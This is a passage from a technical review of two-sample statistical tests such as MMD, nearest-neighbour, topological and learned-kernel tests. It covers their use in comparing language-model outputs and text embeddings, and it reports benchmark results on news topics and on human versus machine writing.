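| 100 | 0.78 | −9.6 to 13.6 | no | no |
| 2,000 | 0.21 | −0.6 to 4.6 | no | yes |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.8 to 3.2 | yes | yes |

With 100 answers, the p-value is high, yet prompt B might produce "yes" 13 points more often. With 10,000 answers, the difference between the prompts is detectable but small enough that they are equivalent for this purpose. *NOLLI* (2026) reports real examples of such small but detectable differences. It compared how well language models solve puzzles in English and Korean, with an equivalence margin of 10 points. All twelve models in the analysis passed the equivalence test, although four had statistically significant differences of at most 4.8 points between the languages.

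Liu and Gandy have developed equivalence tests for the MMD, which could compare whole answers. Their more reliable test uses the fact that the true MMD is at most the MMD between the two samples plus each sample's distance from the distribution it came from. Those two distances are estimated by repeatedly resampling from each sample. The distributions count as equivalent if the observed MMD plus a 95% allowance for the distances is below the margin.

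Declaring two prompts equivalent takes many answers. Suppose two answers to the same prompt have an average similarity of 0.6 under a Gaussian kernel. With 100 answers per prompt, two samples from identical distributions typically have a biased MMD of about 0.09, and the allowance is at least about 0.13, so the margin has to be above 0.22 (a squared MMD of about 0.05). With 1,000 answers per prompt, the squared margin could be about 0.005. A version of the test that uses a normal approximation has more power but declares equivalence too often when the margin is small. This happened with images of the digit 1 mixed with some 3s, while the more cautious version kept its error rate under control.

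Liu and Gandy also suggest choosing the margin from the data, by taking the smallest one that gives the test a desired power. But this margin depends on the sample size, so an experimenter with few answers gets a wide margin and can declare very different prompts equivalent. It is better to base the margin on a difference that matters. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), for example, set a margin of 5 points for comparing eight models within one group, because the gap between that group and another was 30 to 48 points.

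The tolerance test of Richter and colleagues differs from an equivalence test, which also uses a limit on the distance, because its null hypothesis is that the distributions are close. Failing to reject that hypothesis does not show that it is true, just as in a test of exact equality. The ten runs that did not flag Aya-23-35B are therefore not evidence that its translations match Llama 3 70B's to within the tolerance. Those runs stopped at 600 samples, which may have been too few to detect a difference larger than the tolerance.

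## Benchmarks of the kernel test against other tests on text

Several studies have compared MMD with other two-sample tests on data from sources known to differ. Most of these studies propose a rival test and include MMD as a baseline, so MMD's score is hard to interpret without knowing the settings used.

### News articles on different topics

For *A Two-Sample Test of Text Generation Similarity*, Xu, Qian and colleagues (2025) used AG News, a collection of news articles in four topics: world, sports, business, and science and technology. In each trial, they drew 100 or 500 articles from one topic and as many from another. For negative controls, they drew both sets from the same topic. They compared four tests at the 0.05 level:

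- Their own test measures how predictable the articles are. It trains a small language model on some articles from both sets, then uses it to find the average negative log probability per word in each remaining article. It compares the averages of the two sets much as a t-test would.
- The topic-model test finds ten groups of words that tend to occur together and estimates each group's share of every article. It compares the average shares using Hotelling's T², which extends the t-test to several numbers at once.
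- The classifier test trains a program on some of the articles to tell the two sets apart. It rejects if the program sorts the remaining articles better than chance.
- The MMD test represents each article by its word counts, with settings from a theoretical paper on Gaussian kernels.

The table gives the range of false positive rates over the four topics, and the range of power over the six pairs of topics.

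| Test | False positives, 100 articles | Power, 100 articles | False positives, 500 articles | Power, 500 articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability, one split | 5.1–6.0% | 71–94% | 5.5–7.0% | 100% |
| Predictability, ten splits | 5.9–7.3% | 90–100% | 7.9–9.9% | 100% |
| Topic model | 4.1–5.7% | 17–41% | 3.9–4.4% | 81–100% |
| Classifier | 5.5–7.2% | 10–23% | 5.4–6.9% | 74–92% |
| MMD | 4.0–5.1% | 25–71% | 0.0% | 45–78% |

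With 100 articles per set, MMD had higher power than the topic-model and classifier tests on all six pairs. Its power averaged 53%, compared with the roughly 25% that Xu and colleagues report for the competing methods. With 500 articles, MMD had lower power than both tests on all six pairs, and its power to distinguish world news from science news even fell slightly, from 62.0% to 60.5%.

The zeros in the last row suggest why. The rate should have been about 5% for all four topics, so the threshold was far too high, probably because it came from a large-sample formula that doesn't suit these data. The word counts also put MMD at a disadvantage, because they treat "goal" and "match" as no more alike than "goal" and "inflation". With sentence embeddings, Mukherjee and Chang needed only 7 to 15 patent abstracts per field. That result may not carry over to news articles, but MMD can clearly do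 better than it did in this comparison.

The predictability test does detect differences between the news topics. Combining ten splits raised its false positive rate, but a more cautious way of combining them kept the rate between 2.1% and 3.1% with 100 articles and still gave 80% to 99% power. However, the test compares only average predictability, so it would miss opposite advice given in equally predictable words.

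The study's simulations also suit this kind of test, because the two sets of documents differed only in how strongly the words in a document depended on each other, which directly affects how well a language model can predict them. Each document had 25 words, and every word was equally common in both sets. In one setting with a large difference and 100 documents per set, the ten-split test had 85% power and MMD had 55%. MMD's false positive rate was normal in these simulations, at 3.5% to 5.4%.

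### Counting nearest neighbours

*ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) proposes a test that treats one sample as a reference. The test finds each reference text's nearest neighbour among all the other texts in both samples and counts how often that neighbour is also a reference text. With 250 texts per sample and no difference between the distributions, the count should be about 125. The test rejects if the count is much higher. An older test by Norbert Henze (1988) makes this count for each sample and adds the two.

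The researchers first compared the tests on normal distributions with 2 to 2,500 dimensions, using 250 points per sample and a significance level of 0.05. Their MMD test used the median bandwidth and label shuffling, a sound but untuned default. MMD and Hotelling's test had the most power when only the means differed. When only the spread differed, ASK-NN had the most power, followed by MMD, and Henze's test had almost none.

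Nearest neighbours are poor at detecting a shifted mean because any single distance is noisy. In 2,500 dimensions, the squared distance between two points from the same distribution averages 5,000 and typically varies by about 141. Shifting the mean of one sample by 2 adds only 4 to the average squared distance between the samples. This barely changes which points are nearest neighbours, but MMD can detect it because it averages over 62,500 pairs of points, one from each sample.

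A change in spread has a much larger effect. Suppose the points in the second sample are twice as spread out as the reference points. In d dimensions, the typical squared distances are then

- 2d between two reference points,
- 5d between a reference point and a point from the second sample,
- 8d between two points from the second sample.

In high dimensions, nearly every point in either sample therefore has a reference point as its nearest neighbour. ASK-NN counts about 250 instead of 125 and rejects. Henze's test adds 250 from the reference sample and 0 from the other, and the total of 250 is almost exactly the count expected when there is no difference.

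The same distances imply that the test can fail when the reference sample is the more spread-out one. The ASK-NN count then falls towards zero, and the test doesn't reject because it rejects only when the count is high. The experiments did not cover this case, since the reference sample was the narrower one in all the simulations of spread. Zakharov and colleagues prove that the test detects any difference with enough data, but 250 points in hundreds of dimensions can be far too few for that guarantee to help. Someone who used the current prompt's answers as the reference could detect an instruction that makes answers more varied and miss one that makes them more uniform. Running the test in both directions would help, as it would with distribution-based perturbation analysis. MMD doesn't need a second run because it gives the same result whichever prompt comes first.

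The comparison on real text used abstracts written by people and by GPT-4, embedded with multilingual-e5-large. Most of the tests detected the difference at moderate sample sizes, so this experiment gives little evidence about which is best. ASK-NN can compute its p-value from a formula, without shuffling the labels, but on these embeddings that gave a false positive rate that differed from 5%. Shuffling the labels brought the rate close to 5% and preserved most of the test's power. The paper plots these rates as curves and gives no exact figures.

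The researchers also used the statistics to score how far a model's answer departs from its prompt, by comparing the model's internal states on the words of each. They then measured how well these scores separated unsupported answers from supported ones, using the area under the curve (AUC). ASK-NN had a higher AUC than MMD in five of six comparisons, but by 0.03 or less in four of them. In the fifth, which tested Llama 2 on conversational questions, ASK-NN scored 0.78 and MMD 0.68.

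### Changes that leave the average in place

*Persistent Homology for Distribution Drift Detection in LLM Embedding Streams* (Yang, ICML 2026) tested a topological method on changes that leave the average embedding roughly or exactly the same. The method grows a ball around every embedding and records the sizes at which separate clusters join. It then measures how far one sample's list of sizes would have to shift to match the other's.

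When the embeddings were rearranged around exactly the same centre, this method reached an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.782 for the best of six conventional methods, MMD with a Gaussian kernel. Conventional methods did better when the mix of subtopics changed, and every method detected changes of style only moderately well. This pattern makes sense because the list of joining sizes describes how texts cluster and ignores where the clusters are. If all the answers moved to a new subject but kept the same spacing, the list would not change.

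Yang's abstract doesn't give the bandwidth, which can matter a lot. In a later study, *How fine a change can moments see?*, Kaleche (2026) took batches of 200 text embeddings, made the texts in some batches less diverse, and then stretched and shifted those batches to restore their original mean and covariance exactly. MMD barely detected the change at the median bandwidth, with an AUC of 0.60, but its AUC was 1.00 at a quarter of the median or less. Yang tested a different change, so these results don't show that a smaller bandwidth would have closed the gap there, but they make it a real possibility.

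Kaleche also set each method's threshold on 2,000 unchanged batches and counted how many of 200 changed batches the method detected. The embeddings came from forum posts and were reduced to nine dimensions.

| Method | Caught at 5% false positives | Caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| MMD, small bandwidth | 100% | 100% |
| Kurtosis | 100% | 100% |
| Topology, total persistence | 94% | 75% |
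| Nearest-neighbour density | 78% | 64% |
| Topology, first landscape | 6% | 0% |

Kurtosis, which averages the fourth power of each text's covariance-adjusted distance from the centre, took a twenty-fifth of MMD's computing time. The two topological rows summarise the same record in different ways, but only one is useful. A poor choice of summary can therefore make topology look weak, just as a poor choice of bandwidth can make MMD look weak.

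Kurtosis is a single fixed feature, so a test based on it can miss changes that leave kurtosis the same. Kaleche used an optimiser to alter the embeddings while matching their original mean, covariance, neighbour distances and kurtosis. The AUC fell to 0.61 for kurtosis and 0.60 for the landscape, but stayed at 1.00 for MMD with a small bandwidth.

This comparison favors MMD because Kaleche knew which bandwidths worked on the change. He proposes matching the bandwidth to the size of the change. To test this rule, he replaced a small share of a batch with a tight cluster of known radius and tried 24 bandwidths. Over 26 runs, the best bandwidth had a median of 1.12 times the radius, but it ranged from 0.65 to 4.07 times. In the setting where the best bandwidth varied most, a second bandwidth close to the median distance worked about equally well.

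An instruction that turns 5% of a chatbot's answers into the same stock refusal would create a tight cluster of this kind. The experimenter rarely knows the cluster's size beforehand, and Kaleche's method estimates it by comparing the changed batches with the unchanged ones, which uses the labels. It is safer to search several bandwidths, such as the median, half the median and a quarter of the median, putting the statistics on a common scale and repeating the search after every shuffle.

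### Kernels trained to separate two groups

Learning a kernel means training a neural network instead of adjusting only one number, the bandwidth. The network turns each text into new features, which a Gaussian kernel then compares. It is trained to maximise the estimated squared MMD divided by its standard deviation, the ratio that largely determines power in the formula given earlier.

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues measured how much this helps to distinguish human writing from machine writing. They used human answers from HC3, a collection of human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions, and machine answers from ChatGPT and older models. Their network built on the features of a detector already trained to recognise GPT-2 text. They tested on 100 paragraphs at the 0.05 significance level, treating each sentence as one observation.

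| Test | Power, ChatGPT only | Power, ChatGPT and two GPT-2 models | Power, a model absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD, Gaussian kernel with tuned bandwidth | 27% | 20% | 8% |
| Classifier, using its raw scores | 88% | 56% | 30% |
| MMD, learned kernel | 91% | 62% | 32% |
| MMD-MP | 92% | 80% | 60% |

The first two columns come from kernels and classifiers trained on 1,000 paragraphs. The Gaussian kernel was at a disadvantage by design because only its bandwidth could be trained. Zhang and colleagues report no false positive rates, although they acknowledge that sentences from one paragraph are not independent.

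The learned kernel lost much of its power when the machine texts came from three models. The squared MMD increases when the texts within each group become more alike, so training pushes the network to represent GPT-2's and ChatGPT's sentences similarly. Zhang and colleagues argue that the features the network learns for this purpose also scatter some of the human texts, which makes the similarities within both groups fluctuate.

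Their remedy, MMD-MP, leaves the similarity between machine texts out of the training objective. Each model's texts can then form their own cluster, as long as they stay far from the human texts. The test itself still uses the full MMD. A variant that instead left out the similarity between human texts reached 76% power with the same three models, so dropping either term brought most of the improvement.

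### Why training needs its own texts

A network trained on labelled texts can find a difference between any two sets. If 40 answers are embedded as 384 numbers each and divided at random into two groups, a flat boundary can separate the groups perfectly unless some embeddings coincide or line up exactly. A kernel trained on these answers would make the groups look very different, and shuffling the labels afterwards would not correct for this, because the kernel was fitted only to the original grouping.

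The remedies are the same as for a bandwidth chosen with the labels, but retraining after each of 500 shuffles would mean training 500 more networks, so it is more practical to train on one part of the answers and test on the rest. The language model in Xu and colleagues' predictability test, by contrast, learns from both sets without seeing the labels, so shuffling would be valid even without a split. Xu and colleagues split the articles because their formula for the p-value treats the model as fixed in advance.

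One prompt can produce several kinds of answer, just as a group of texts can come from several models. Suppose a new instruction makes a chatbot answer some questions with a list, some with an essay and some with a refusal. Training a kernel in the ordinary way would push up the measured similarity between the refusals and the lists, which could make the test unstable. With MMD-MP, the experimenter could put the answers to the more uniform prompt in place of the human texts and leave the similarity between the varied answers out of the training. These experiments don't directly show what to do when both prompts produce several kinds of answer. An untrained Gaussian kernel avoids the instability, though varied answers can still make its estimate noisier.

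The training answers also need to include every kind of answer that matters. In the table, even MMD-MP had only 60% power against a model it had not trained on. A learned kernel may miss refusals if they are so rare that they appear only in the test half. Splitting the answers also reduces power, since an experimenter who has 40 per prompt and trains on half has only 20 per prompt left for the test. With so few answers, it is usually better to use a general embedding with a Gaussian kernel and keep all the answers for the test. Training makes more sense when the experimenter can easily generate another thousand answers.
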